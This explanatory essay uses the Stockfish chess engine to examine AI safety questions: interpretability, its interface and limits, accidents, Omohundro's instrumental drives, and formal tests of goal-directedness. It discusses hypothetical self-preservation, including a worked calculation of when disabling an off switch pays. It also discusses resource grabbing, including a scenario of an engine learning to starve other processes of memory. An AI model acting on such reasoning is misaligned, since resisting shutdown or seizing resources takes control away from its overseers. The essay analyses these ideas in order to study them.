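A released version of Stockfish doesn't learn from the games it plays, because playing doesn't change its network's weights. The weights are in a file that normally comes inside the program. The file's name includes part of a hash calculated from its contents, so if anything changed a weight, the file would almost certainly no longer match its name.

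Stockfish adapts in a limited way while it runs. It stores positions and which moves worked well, and it keeps what its developers call a correction history. If the search repeatedly shows that the network's scores are too high or too low in a certain kind of position, the engine adjusts its scores for similar positions. Stockfish 18 made extensive use of this, and its developers credit the refined search with better judgement of fortresses. But the corrections are stored separately from the network and disappear when the program closes.

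Since November 2025, several copies of Stockfish on one computer have been able to share a single set of weights in memory. This works because no copy needs to change them. To improve the network, somebody has to train a new one, and users have to install it. The project as a whole learns from experience through this work by people.

### What people can and cannot read

Stockfish is open source, but not all of it is understandable. A programmer can follow the search code and find out why Stockfish skipped a particular move. The constants in that code may be hard to justify, but what each one does is clear.

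Anyone can download the evaluation network and inspect every weight, but no weight or group of weights has a label such as "king safety". People can still experiment with the network, for instance by removing a piece and seeing how the score changes, but the result tells them about one position and doesn't give them a general rule. The developers themselves learned of the small network's trouble with fortresses from a test game.

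Stockfish's developers don't always understand the effects of their changes either. In August 2026, they adopted a network trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They mainly wanted training to be faster and use less memory. To their surprise, the new network was slower to run but seemed to do better in longer games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) includes the developers' comment that it was "unclear what exactly causes" either effect. The network failed a test of fast games, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses, and then passed two tests of much slower ones. The developers adopted it anyway because the results were good enough.

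Since August 2020, Stockfish has relied on a learned function that nobody fully understands, which has made it much stronger. It is therefore a mistake to describe it as a transparent program that follows rules people wrote, though that description was much closer to the truth before the change. The difference between learned functions and rules written by people also matters in some legal definitions of AI.

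The switch to NNUE made Stockfish's judgements harder to explain and may have introduced mistakes that nobody has found yet. It did not make the engine more dangerous, because Stockfish's harmlessness comes from being able to choose only legal moves, rather than from people being able to read how it scores positions. Even if somebody secretly trained the network to give terrible scores, the engine would only play chess badly.

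## What the engine is connected to

A move Stockfish chooses has no effect until something outside the engine reads it, usually the program that draws the board. The two programs communicate through the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a set of text commands. *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (Meyer-Kahlen, 2004) specifies that all this text goes through standard input and output, the ordinary channels that command-line programs use.

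### A request and its answer

A request for a move can take just two lines. In an example from Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the first line is `position startpos moves e2e4`, which describes a game where White has moved the king's pawn two squares. The second is `go movetime 1000`, which gives the engine about one second to find a reply for Black.

Stockfish starts searching and prints progress reports as the rounds of iterative deepening go by. The report at 47 milliseconds included these items:

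| Text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `depth 9` | The search is on its ninth round |
| `seldepth 11` | The deepest line so far is 11 plies long |
| `score cp -35` | Black is slightly worse, at −0.35 |
| `nodes 16924` | The search has covered 16,924 positions |
| `pv e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 …` | The best line starts with Black's king's pawn |

When the time runs out, the engine prints `bestmove` and the move it has chosen, and then waits for another command.

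The board program can interrupt the search at any point with `stop`, or close the engine with `quit`. Meyer-Kahlen's specification requires an engine to read commands even while it is searching. In one documentation example of an open-ended search, Stockfish printed a report at 170 milliseconds, received `stop`, and printed its last report at 184 milliseconds.

If an engine hangs and ignores these commands, the operating system can still end it. OpenBench, a system for testing chess engines, routinely forces engines to close "because some engines misbehave", according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260801-0446* (2026). OpenBench does this with a Linux signal that an ordinary program cannot block.

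The engine's output contains no explanations, and Stockfish's developer documentation states that the engine cannot comment on its own moves. Websites that call a move a "blunder" add the label themselves, based on the engine's scores. Loss-of-control scenarios involve abilities such as persuasion and deception, which would be very hard to exercise through a channel that carries little besides moves and numbers.

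### What the process can use

Stockfish also needs memory, processor time and files. The user sets the number of processor threads (one by default, up to 1,024) and the memory for the transposition table (16 megabytes by default). For long analysis, Stockfish's FAQ recommends giving the table as much memory as possible while leaving some for the operating system and other programs.

The engine reads its network's weights and, if the user has supplied them, endgame tablebases. It can also write all its communication to a log file if the user turns this on, and Stockfish's code includes a command that saves a copy of the network.

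Since August 2026, the Linux version has communicated with other copies of Stockfish on the same computer, as well as with the board program. According to Next Chess Move's record of the change, each copy opens a local socket, a channel between programs on one machine, in a shared temporary folder. A background thread listens there and gives new copies access to the neural network weights already in memory. The copies exchange messages only to share this memory, and the search is not involved.

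Stockfish keeps its transposition table and move statistics from one move to the next, and the command `ucinewgame` clears them. It doesn't need to store the game, because the board program normally sends the full list of moves with every request. The engine uses that list to detect when a position has occurred three times, which allows a draw.

### Bad input and ordinary bugs

For years, Stockfish treated any position it received as valid, and the board program was supposed to do the checking. The FAQ explained that complete checks are complicated to write and that UCI has no established way to report such an error. *I'm experiencing Stockfish 16.1 failing to respond*, a 2024 post on the project's GitHub page, reports that the engine never replied when a user sent a position in which Black had no rooks but was still marked as able to castle.

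In March 2026, the developer Tomasz Sobczyk made the engine exit when it received a bad position, hoping to end "these weekly issues". Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) explains that the new checks reject malformed descriptions and positions that the engine might not handle correctly. Some positions that could not arise in a legal game still pass, because Stockfish can analyse them without trouble.

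Stockfish 19 has stricter checks for positions and commands. If a check fails, the engine prints `CRITICAL ERROR` with the command and the reason, then immediately ends its own process, according to Stockfish's announcement.

There is a good case for letting an engine crash when it receives bad data. In *UCI "position" question*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Ben Vining argued that a crash makes the error impossible to overlook and keeps the bad data from causing trouble deeper in the program. H. G. Muller objected that people would blame the engine for the board program's mistake, and wanted the engine to print a message first. Stockfish 19 prints a message and then crashes.

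Other bugs may be unrelated to this policy. *Crash in Stockfish*, a page from the crash tracker of the Linux distribution Fedora, records 86 crashes of Stockfish 17 and 17.1 between November 2024 and January 2026. All were segmentation faults, which generally means the program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to and the operating system shut it down.

### Two kinds of limit

Those crashes involve the operating system's limits on what the whole process can do, such as which files it can open. These limits depend on how the machine is set up, whereas the list of legal moves, which limits what the search can choose, is the same on every computer.

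Stockfish normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it. On a typical home computer, the operating system would let it read that person's photos or connect to the internet, but its code has no instructions for doing either.

A serious enough bug could change that. Attackers sometimes take over a program by sending it malformed data that overwrites part of its memory, and programs written in C++, as Stockfish is, are prone to this. If somebody took over Stockfish this way, the list of legal moves would offer no protection, and only the operating system would limit the damage. A website that analyses positions from strangers therefore has a good reason to run the engine in a container, which restricts the files and memory it can reach. But the danger comes from the attacker, and the engine's skill at chess doesn't add to it. A much simpler program, such as a calculator, could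 have the same flaw if it were badly written.

### Where the output goes

Even when Stockfish works perfectly, its moves can do harm if they reach the wrong recipient. The most familiar misuse is cheating at tournaments, which organisers can deal with by searching players or banning phones.

Connecting an engine to a robot arm is more dangerous. In July 2022, a chess robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to make a move. Four adults struggled to free him. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the federation had rented the robot, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident.

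A Russian chess official said the boy had apparently broken a safety rule by not waiting for the robot to finish, according to International Business Times. The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022) reports that the boy returned the next day, with his finger in a cast, to finish the tournament.

The robot's capture was an ordinary chess move. The boy was hurt because the arm was strong enough to break a finger and didn't let go, and because the setup relied on a small child remembering to wait. The same accident could have happened with a stronger engine or a much weaker one.

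Software can do far more damage than this without being clever. On 1 August 2012, a fault caused an automated system at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to flood the stock market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) traced the fault to a function that Knight no longer used but had left in its order router. A change in 2005 had broken the function, and a botched update in late July 2012 reactivated it. The function couldn't tell when an order had been filled, so the router kept sending more.

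During the 45-minute malfunction, the router sent over 4 million orders in response to 212 from customers. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million. The losses brought the company close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Simple precautions could have limited the damage. Another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm did not adequately check the orders leaving the router against those coming in, and its risk-monitoring tool couldn't stop trading automatically when losses or positions grew too large. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes how orders continued to go out while staff looked for the fault.

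People could still stop the machine in both accidents, although it took four adults in one case and most of an hour in the other, so neither was a loss of control in the sense that worries AI researchers. Both show how much the harm depends on what a program's output is connected to. If somebody wrote a script that bought shares whenever Stockfish moved a knight, the engine could lose that person a lot of money while still choosing its moves only for their effect on the game.

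### Could an engine learn to take resources?

A chess engine also affects the computer it runs on. Its search uses processor time and memory that other programs may need, and the list of legal moves does not limit this use. Commenters on an AI safety forum disagreed about whether a game program could learn to take advantage of its resource use.

The sceptics pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever shutting down other programs to get more computing power. A search through chess moves, they argued, would never hit on the idea. A commenter on the other side replied that it wouldn't need to have the idea. The example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search:

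1. The search stores more and more positions, and the programmer has forgotten to limit its memory or has set the limit wrongly.
2. The computer runs out of memory. Linux then kills a program to free some up, and it may not pick the one that caused the problem.
3. With the freed memory, the search can examine more positions, so it plays better and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces whatever came before the wins, including a habit of searching very widely early in the game.

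The program would have learned to kill its neighbours without representing them. The commenter compared this to an evolved tic-tac-toe program that made the board so large that its opponents crashed.

Even this commenter thought that AlphaZero might not learn the trick, because the benefit could look like random noise to its network. A program whose network directly controlled how the search expands would be more likely to learn it. The main reply was that the scenario depends entirely on details of the code and the operating system, and that a programmer who looked at those details could prevent the problem with a simple cap on memory, without needing a general theory of goals.

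The reply's remedy is right, but needing it means that a list of legal moves is not a complete boundary, since somebody must also set the memory limit correctly. The side effect can develop only if something learned influences how the program uses the computer, that use helps it win, and training rewards wins on a real machine.

Stockfish's network training doesn't meet these conditions. The network learns from a fixed collection of scored positions, so training doesn't reward it for winning games on a live computer. A strange score couldn't make the transposition table grow, because the user sets its size and new entries replace old ones when it fills up.

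Fishtest comes closer, because it rewards wins on real computers. One change let copies of Stockfish share their weights. It did not affect how the engine chooses moves, but it used less memory and made the engine up to 38% faster on machines with many processor cores that were running many games at once. According to Next Chess Move, the change gained 4.69 Elo points on Fishtest and about 25 on such a machine. In principle, a change that slowed down the opponent's program would also win more games and look like an improvement.

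The main obstacle is that people write Stockfish's code and other people can read it before the project accepts it. Sobczyk, who wrote the weight-sharing change, published a long explanation of how it affected the computer's memory. Fishtest's automatic tuning only adjusts numbers that a developer has selected, such as how much to shorten a search. Tuning might happen to produce a number that suits the memory hardware of the volunteers' computers, a very mild version of the effect, but it couldn't add code that shuts down another program.

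This protection would be much weaker if an AI system wrote the changes and the project automatically accepted any version that won enough games. A version that won by depriving its opponent of memory could then pass, even though all its moves were legal.

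## Whether a chess engine has goals, and why it does not resist being switched off

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. His main example was a robot that plays chess. A chess program that learned to take memory from other programs would be a mild case of what he predicted. He presented the argument in March 2008, eight months before the first release of Stockfish. Stockfish has since become far stronger than any human, and it still stops when a user tells it to.

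### Omohundro's chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the robot a single objective, which is to win as many games as possible against good players. Many other things then become worth doing:

- staying switched on, because an unplugged robot cannot win games;
- making copies of itself, so that the loss of one machine matters less;
- getting more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks;
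- improving its search algorithms;
- keeping its objective, because a robot that also has to play checkers will play less chess.

Each of these is an **instrumental subgoal**, a goal worth pursuing because it helps achieve almost any other goal. Omohundro calls them "drives" and argues that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Nothing in the robot's objective penalizes theft or even murder. If somebody kept trying to unplug the robot, killing that person would raise its expected number of wins.

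Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Critics told him that this applied only to systems that had evolved, or only to emotional ones. He thinks it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria.

The conditional is hard to dispute, but it takes a good deal for granted about the machine. Its premises are roughly these:

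1. The machine's objective depends on what happens after the moment when somebody might switch it off.
2. Its world model includes the machine itself and the off switch, so it can predict that being off would mean fewer wins.
3. Its action set includes something that makes a shutdown less likely.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected score, and its objective doesn't penalise the harm that the action does.

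Omohundro states several of these assumptions explicitly. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", and he assumes it can model the future effects of those actions to some extent.

Stockfish chooses the move with the best score, and that score doesn't account for harm to people. Its objective also concerns the future, though only up to the end of the current game. But its model of the world contains no off switch, and it can choose only legal moves.

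Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into $n$ regions. At each step, a machine chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available there. If region $i$ ends up in state $s_i$, the machine values the outcome at

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

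and it follows whichever feasible plan makes $U$ largest.

Suppose the machine is indifferent to one region, meaning that $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. It may still have a reason to act there, for instance to build solar panels that produce more energy than it takes to build and run them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding such a project to a plan never lowers $U$, provided the project uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves free. It raises $U$ if the extra energy makes a better plan possible somewhere else. People who live in such a region therefore cannot count on the machine to leave them alone.

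The paper acknowledges that its theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They still help show how Stockfish differs from the machine in the paper's model. Both look for the best plan, but Stockfish has a much more limited set to choose from. Its search includes only actions on the board, and nothing it can win there, not even a queen, allows it to act anywhere else.

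### A goal that refers only to chess

Broersen (2018), in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, calls Omohundro's claim about chess programs a major mistake. Broersen, a researcher at Utrecht University, doubts that such programs have goals at all, since people write the algorithm and define the space it searches. His main objection is that even if it is useful to speak of a program's goal, that goal is to win within a search space that people have defined as the game of chess. He argues that the goal has no meaning outside that space, so extra computing power could not lead the program to torture grandmasters.

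One of Omohundro's warnings therefore doesn't apply to chess engines. In his talk, he dismisses using operating-system barriers to stop a machine from modifying itself, because an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Stockfish's search deals only with what is on the board, so a file permission never comes up in it.

The talk also discusses a robot whose objective is to maximize the number in its win counter. It could increase the number directly and stop playing. Stockfish also keeps scores in memory, but it chooses only among chess moves, which don't include changing a number in memory.

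Broersen concedes that a program with a wider search space could find the tactics Omohundro describes. If people taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, he writes, they should not be surprised when it killed its opponent. He thinks bringing up such machines begs the question. But Omohundro's robot, which can hire a tutor or rob a bank, was already such a machine, so he and Broersen disagree less than it seems.

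They do disagree about what ordinary programs will become. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to develop these drives as it learned and improved itself. Stockfish has improved for 18 years without any sign of them, which is good evidence that strength at chess alone doesn't produce them. It is much weaker evidence about machines that rewrite themselves, because people made all the improvements to Stockfish and mostly chose them to win chess games.

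A search can choose only options within its search space, but a program might pick up side effects in training, like the memory habit, that fall outside it. Broersen slightly overstates the limit when he calls it "impossible by definition" for a program to step outside its search space.

Other critics accept that a powerful machine could act in many ways, but dispute which actions it would choose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser's view that intelligent systems tend to become ethical, Hall's view that they would behave well to gain from trade, and Tipler's view that resources are too abundant to fight over. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model, a machine trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking what it wants by force. None of this explains why Stockfish is harmless, because it can neither trade nor use force.

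### Shutdown as a calculation

Suppose that somebody may switch an engine off during a game, with the same probability $p$ whatever move it plays, and that an interrupted game is worth nothing. Let $V$ be a move's expected score if the game continues. The move is then worth

$$(1-p)V$$

If the chance of being switched off is $p = 0.2$, a move with an expected score of 0.9 is worth 0.72, and a move with an expected score of 0.6 is worth 0.48. Every move loses a fifth of its value, so the ranking stays the same. An engine that accounted for the risk would choose the same moves as one that didn't.

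Disabling the switch could be added as an option, although it is not a chess move. It would take some time away from the search and lower the expected score to 0.85, but it would remove the risk.

| Option | Expected score if the game continues | Risk of shutdown | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chess move | 0.90 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Weaker chess move | 0.60 | 20% | 0.48 |
| Disable the switch, then play | 0.85 | 0% | 0.85 |

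Disabling the switch is now the best option, even though it makes the engine's chess slightly worse. In general, an action that removes the risk and leaves an expected score of $W$ is better than the best move when

$$p > 1 - \frac{W}{V}$$

In this example, the threshold is about 5.6%, so even a fairly small risk of shutdown would be enough.

To resist being switched off, the engine needs an option to disable the switch and a calculation that includes the risk $p$. If it could disable the switch but ignored $p$, it would compare 0.85 with 0.90 and play chess. If its calculation included $p$ but it had only legal moves to choose from, it would play the same move as before. Stockfish has no option to disable the switch and doesn't represent $p$.

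The ranking can change if some moves carry more risk than others. Suppose there is a 1% chance of shutdown on every turn, so longer games are riskier. A certain win in 40 moves is then worth $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67. An attack that wins in 10 moves nine times out of ten is worth $0.9 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.81. An engine that accounted for this risk would choose the attack, which is a mild form of self-protection that uses only legal moves.

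Limiting the engine to legal moves therefore doesn't rule out every response to the threat of shutdown. Another reason Stockfish doesn't resist is that it has no information about the threat. It scores a nearer tablebase win higher than a more distant one, but only because its developers wrote the scoring that way. The scores are the same whether or not anybody is about to turn it off.

The result also depends on what an interrupted game is worth. If it is worth $s$ instead of nothing, a move is worth $(1-p)V + ps$. In the example, disabling the switch gains nothing once $s$ reaches 0.65. But the machine would then have a reason to get itself switched off whenever it expected to score less than 0.65. Omohundro warns more generally that simple proposals tend to create complex incentives. Stockfish's developers never had to solve this problem, because their engine doesn't take interruptions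 into account when it evaluates moves.

### Fighting for pawns

Instrumental subgoals appear in Stockfish's play, but they all concern the position on the board. The rules of chess reward only the result, not capturing a queen or having many legal moves. But an extra queen and the freedom to move pieces help with almost any plan, so a strong engine tries to gain both. Shannon's formula gave explicit points for them. Stockfish's network generally gives better scores to positions with more material, and the search steers towards those positions.

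Omohundro's conditional applies here with a few changes. If the engine's goal is to win, and it wins less often after losing its queen, it should try to keep its queen.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, treats Stockfish's tenacity as a warning. Stockfish 16's pawns are hard to take. He writes that one can imagine a version that casually gives up a pawn or two and still wins, but that it would not be simpler to build. He thinks an engine that searches generally for winning outcomes will also fight for every pawn. He expects superintelligent machines to be just as tenacious about sunlight and other resources.

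The remark about pawns needs some qualification, because a person who doesn't mind losing can quite easily capture three of Stockfish's pawns by giving up a bishop for one and a rook for another. The engine will usually accept these trades because they help it win. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that three pawns are not worth much to a player who has lost the game.

An easygoing version of Stockfish would also be fairly simple to write. It could give away a pawn whenever its score was above +20 and would stay above +15 after the loss. This would take some extra code, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but not much.

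The engine's tendency to hold on to its pieces also depends on its inability to search to the end of the game. If a program could look up the correct result of every position as a win, a draw or a loss, minimax would give the same value to every winning move, including one that gave up a queen for nothing. Stockfish can't search that far in most positions, so an extra pawn improves its chances if the search has missed something.

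A subgoal appears in the engine's play only if pursuing it improves the score, as keeping a pawn usually does. Keeping the computer plugged in doesn't improve the score, because a position gets the same score whether or not someone is about to unplug the computer.

### Does Stockfish want to win?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer as his main example when he introduced the idea of the intentional stance. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what such a machine will do:

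- From the physical stance, a person works out the state of the hardware and applies the laws of nature. This would work in principle but would take a ridiculous amount of effort.
- From the design stance, a person follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine works as its designers intended.
- From the intentional stance, a person assumes that the machine will do whatever is most rational, given its goals and the information it has.

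Even their designers could not predict the moves of the best chess programs of 1971 from their design, because the programs were too complex. An opponent could predict better by working out the best move and expecting the machine to play it. Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs and desires, because people would make the same predictions whatever they called its states. He described its rationality as "pinched and artificial" and did not claim that it had a mind like a person's.

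The accuracy of a prediction from the intentional stance depends on what the predictor assumes the machine knows. Someone who assumes that Stockfish wants to win and that it knows about its power cable will expect it to guard the cable. If they assume instead that it knows only about the board, they will expect it to play chess until the power goes off, which is what happens. It is therefore consistent to say that Stockfish wants to win and doesn't mind being switched off.

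Soares connects wanting with the ability to complete long and difficult tasks. He counts a machine as wanting an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside the machine. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

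Soares argues that long projects in the real world require this sort of persistence because unexpected things keep going wrong. He therefore expects machines that get better at such projects to act more as if they want something, though not necessarily what their designers intended. A machine that is good at getting past obstacles could treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

By this standard, Stockfish wants to win, and Soares treats chess programs as a partial example. Whatever legal moves a human opponent tries, the engine almost always finds a way to win. But it can only get past obstacles on the chessboard. If somebody unplugs it when it is one move from checkmate, it does nothing to stop them.

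On his blog, Computational Complexity, Fortnow rejects this way of talking. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules and has no desires. Its behaviour can be impossible to predict from its code, but he argues that people should not mistake this complexity for agency. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he says, that comes from its training. Some of his readers asked whether human brains do anything but compute. If they don't, something could follow fixed rules and still have desires.

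The dispute over whether a chess engine has genuine desires makes little difference to whether it would resist being switched off. A program can contain instructions to keep itself running without having any desires, as some malware does, and a machine that did have them might not know it had an off switch.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Chess bots do not have goals*, makes a more specific case that chess programs lack goals. It responds to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The post points out that a trained chess program gets no reward for winning, doesn't look for more games to win and doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes. "Trying to win" describes its choices well as long as its only options are chess moves. But many objectives would lead to the same moves, and training on chess does not favor the few that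 would look like trying to win in the wider world.

Most of this fits Stockfish, which has no special tricks for weak players. It also ends its own process when it receives a bad command, which is the opposite of self-preservation.

A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied that nobody there believed a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. The employee thought chess systems are safe "because they're not very general", whether or not they pursue goals. If a system has only a few possible outputs, people can list them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous, but a truly general system has far too many to list.

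Stockfish can send only 1,968 different moves, a list short enough to check. Of these, 1,792 go from one square to another as a queen or a knight would, which covers every piece, and the other 176 are ways to write a pawn promotion.

Counting a system's possible outputs can be misleading, because their effects also depend on what receives them, such as a robot arm, and on how they combine. Stockfish's moves can only combine into a game of chess. A language model also picks each output from a fixed list of short pieces of text, but inspecting that list would reveal very little about what the model might write.

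The LessWrong poster eventually decided that the right criterion was how narrow the training was, not the number of outputs. A language model could learn to play chess well without developing any desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward such a desire. Another commenter emphasised the world model. The Go program AlphaGo represented only the board and the likely moves, so it could learn almost nothing about its opponent as a person.

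Evidence from Stockfish can't settle this disagreement, because its action set, training and world model are all narrow. To find out how much each one matters, researchers would have to study systems in which only some of the three are narrow.

### Testing for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment that could replace some of the argument about words. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it won't change if somebody widens the pipe. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent, since it will change them if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

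Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle square of three. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose somebody changes the ice so that the mouse goes its chosen way only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, so the mouse should now choose left. If it learns about the change and chooses left, it passes the test.

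A similar experiment with Stockfish would be to alter the board program so that the command to move the king's pawn moves the queen's pawn, and vice versa. Stockfish would keep sending the move with the best score, however often the wrong pawn moved. If tournament organisers decided to count stalemate as a win, the engine would still score it as a draw. By this test, Stockfish on its own is not an agent.

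Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an existing thermostat, which would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Stockfish and its developers together also count as an agent, because the developers could rewrite the code, train a new network and test it if the rules of chess changed. Programmers have already adapted the engine to play several chess variants.

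The verdict also depends on how the experimenter describes the system. If an enemy bishop attacks a square, Stockfish will usually stop sending its knight there. An experimenter could treat the bishop as part of how the knight's move affects the game, in which case the engine has adapted and passes. The experimenter could equally treat the bishop as information about the position, and then the engine has only responded to its input. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method gives different answers for different choices of variables.

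The paper also recommends adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or merely affects it by accident. By this test, Stockfish is not trying to influence whether it is switched off. If the chance that the user will close it in the middle of a game rises from zero to 50%, UCI has no command for telling the engine, and its choice of moves won't change. The closest thing to an exception is the chess clock, since Stockfish searches for less time when it has less time left. But its developers wrote that rule to prevent losses on time, and it is unrelated to the power supply.

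MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise this method for giving only a yes or a no. They turn Dennett's idea into a number by measuring how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among $k$ options, the measure is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_q \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(d) - \ln \frac{1}{k}\right]$$

where $d$ is the option that the system chooses. Each $q$ is a prediction for a system that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. In a version of the mouse example without ice, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. With the 20 legal moves of the starting position, the maximum would be about 3.0.

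MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure always gives a system a score of zero for a goal that its choices cannot affect. If a user will close Stockfish at six o'clock whatever moves it plays, those moves cannot be evidence that it is trying to stay on.

The measure is harder to interpret if the user will close the program as soon as the game ends. A system scores just as highly for consistently preventing an outcome as for consistently bringing it about. Stockfish's habit of choosing quick wins could therefore give it a positive score for the goal of staying on, even though winning quickly gets it switched off sooner. The test from Kenton and colleagues avoids this confusion, because Stockfish will win just as quickly if the user decides to leave the program running after the game.

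## How far a chess engine can be predicted, and how it fails

Somebody who assumes that Stockfish wants to win can predict the result of its next game against a person, but probably not its next move. People who call a chess engine predictable could mean any of four things:

1. The same input always produces the same move.
2. A person can foresee the move.
3. A person can foresee the result of the game.
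4. A person can foresee the limits of what the engine will do.

For Stockfish in ordinary use, the answers are roughly no, no, usually and yes.

### The same position twice

Stockfish repeats a search exactly if it runs on one thread, starts with nothing stored from earlier searches and stops after a fixed number of positions. Its developers rely on this when they run each version on a fixed set of test positions and publish the total number of positions it searched. The total for Stockfish 19 was 2,497,913, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). If an edit meant only to tidy the code changes the total, it has altered the search. Making repeated runs of the test identical took some work, and Next Chess Move (2024) lists a fix for this purpose.

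The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes tests for comparing processors, and its 2026 set includes a version of Stockfish. The test compares the engine's output with a stored answer, so it has to run on one thread. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* explains that the parallel methods used by top engines "are not deterministic and cannot reasonably be made deterministic".

When an engine uses several threads, two runs on the same position can give different results, because the threads share one transposition table and small differences in timing affect which thread writes to it first. A thread may find a useful score there in one run and nothing in the next. That changes which lines it cuts short, and therefore what it stores for the other threads. In *stockfish different evaluation values* (2018), a thread on a computer chess forum, a user ran the engine twice on the same position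 with two threads. The best move in the first run was d1 to f3, with a score of −0.52, and in the second it was c1 to d2, with a score of −0.50.

A time limit can also make the engine's choice of move vary, even with one thread. If another program briefly slows the computer down, the search covers fewer positions before time runs out, and it may stop just before it would have switched to a better move. Most people run the engine with a time limit, several threads, or both, so they can't rely on getting the same move twice. This matters more to a developer trying to reproduce a fault than to anyone worried about loss of control, because the engine chooses from the same list of legal moves each time.

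### Foreseeing the move

*Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that people cannot predict the exact moves of a player much better than they are. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they must have given up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it better than themselves. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

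The principle still allows many correct predictions. A beginner can predict Stockfish's move when it has only one legal move, or only one sensible way to recapture a queen. The principle also doesn't apply to games simple enough for people to play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe.

A person could in principle work through the program's calculations on paper, as a commenter on the Arbital page objected. In the network that Stockfish adopted in 2020, the layers after the first take about 17,500 multiplications per position. Someone who did one every ten seconds, day and night, would need two days for a single position and about 450 years for a search of 81,000 positions, which Stockfish finishes in a fraction of a second.

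When Stockfish runs on one thread and searches a fixed number of positions, a second copy with the same settings can predict its moves perfectly in a fraction of a second. Its moves are therefore hard to predict only for people without a computer. A website could check an engine's move before showing it to anyone, but it would need another strong engine to judge whether the move was good.

In one position from the 1997 match, which SPEC includes in its test, Deep Blue was already winning and could have won material at the cost of giving Kasparov some counterplay. Kasparov relied on his general idea of how computers play and expected it to be greedy. Deep Blue played a quieter pawn capture instead, and he suspected the IBM team of foul play.

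### Foreseeing the result

A person can be sure of a result without knowing the moves that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't say which way the friend will turn at the next junction, but can be confident of arriving if the passenger knows where the friend wants to go and that the friend drives well and knows the city.

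Suppose a strong player can guess half of Stockfish's moves. If we treat the guesses as independent, the chance of guessing all of its moves in a 40-move game is $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. The player can still be almost certain that Stockfish will win.

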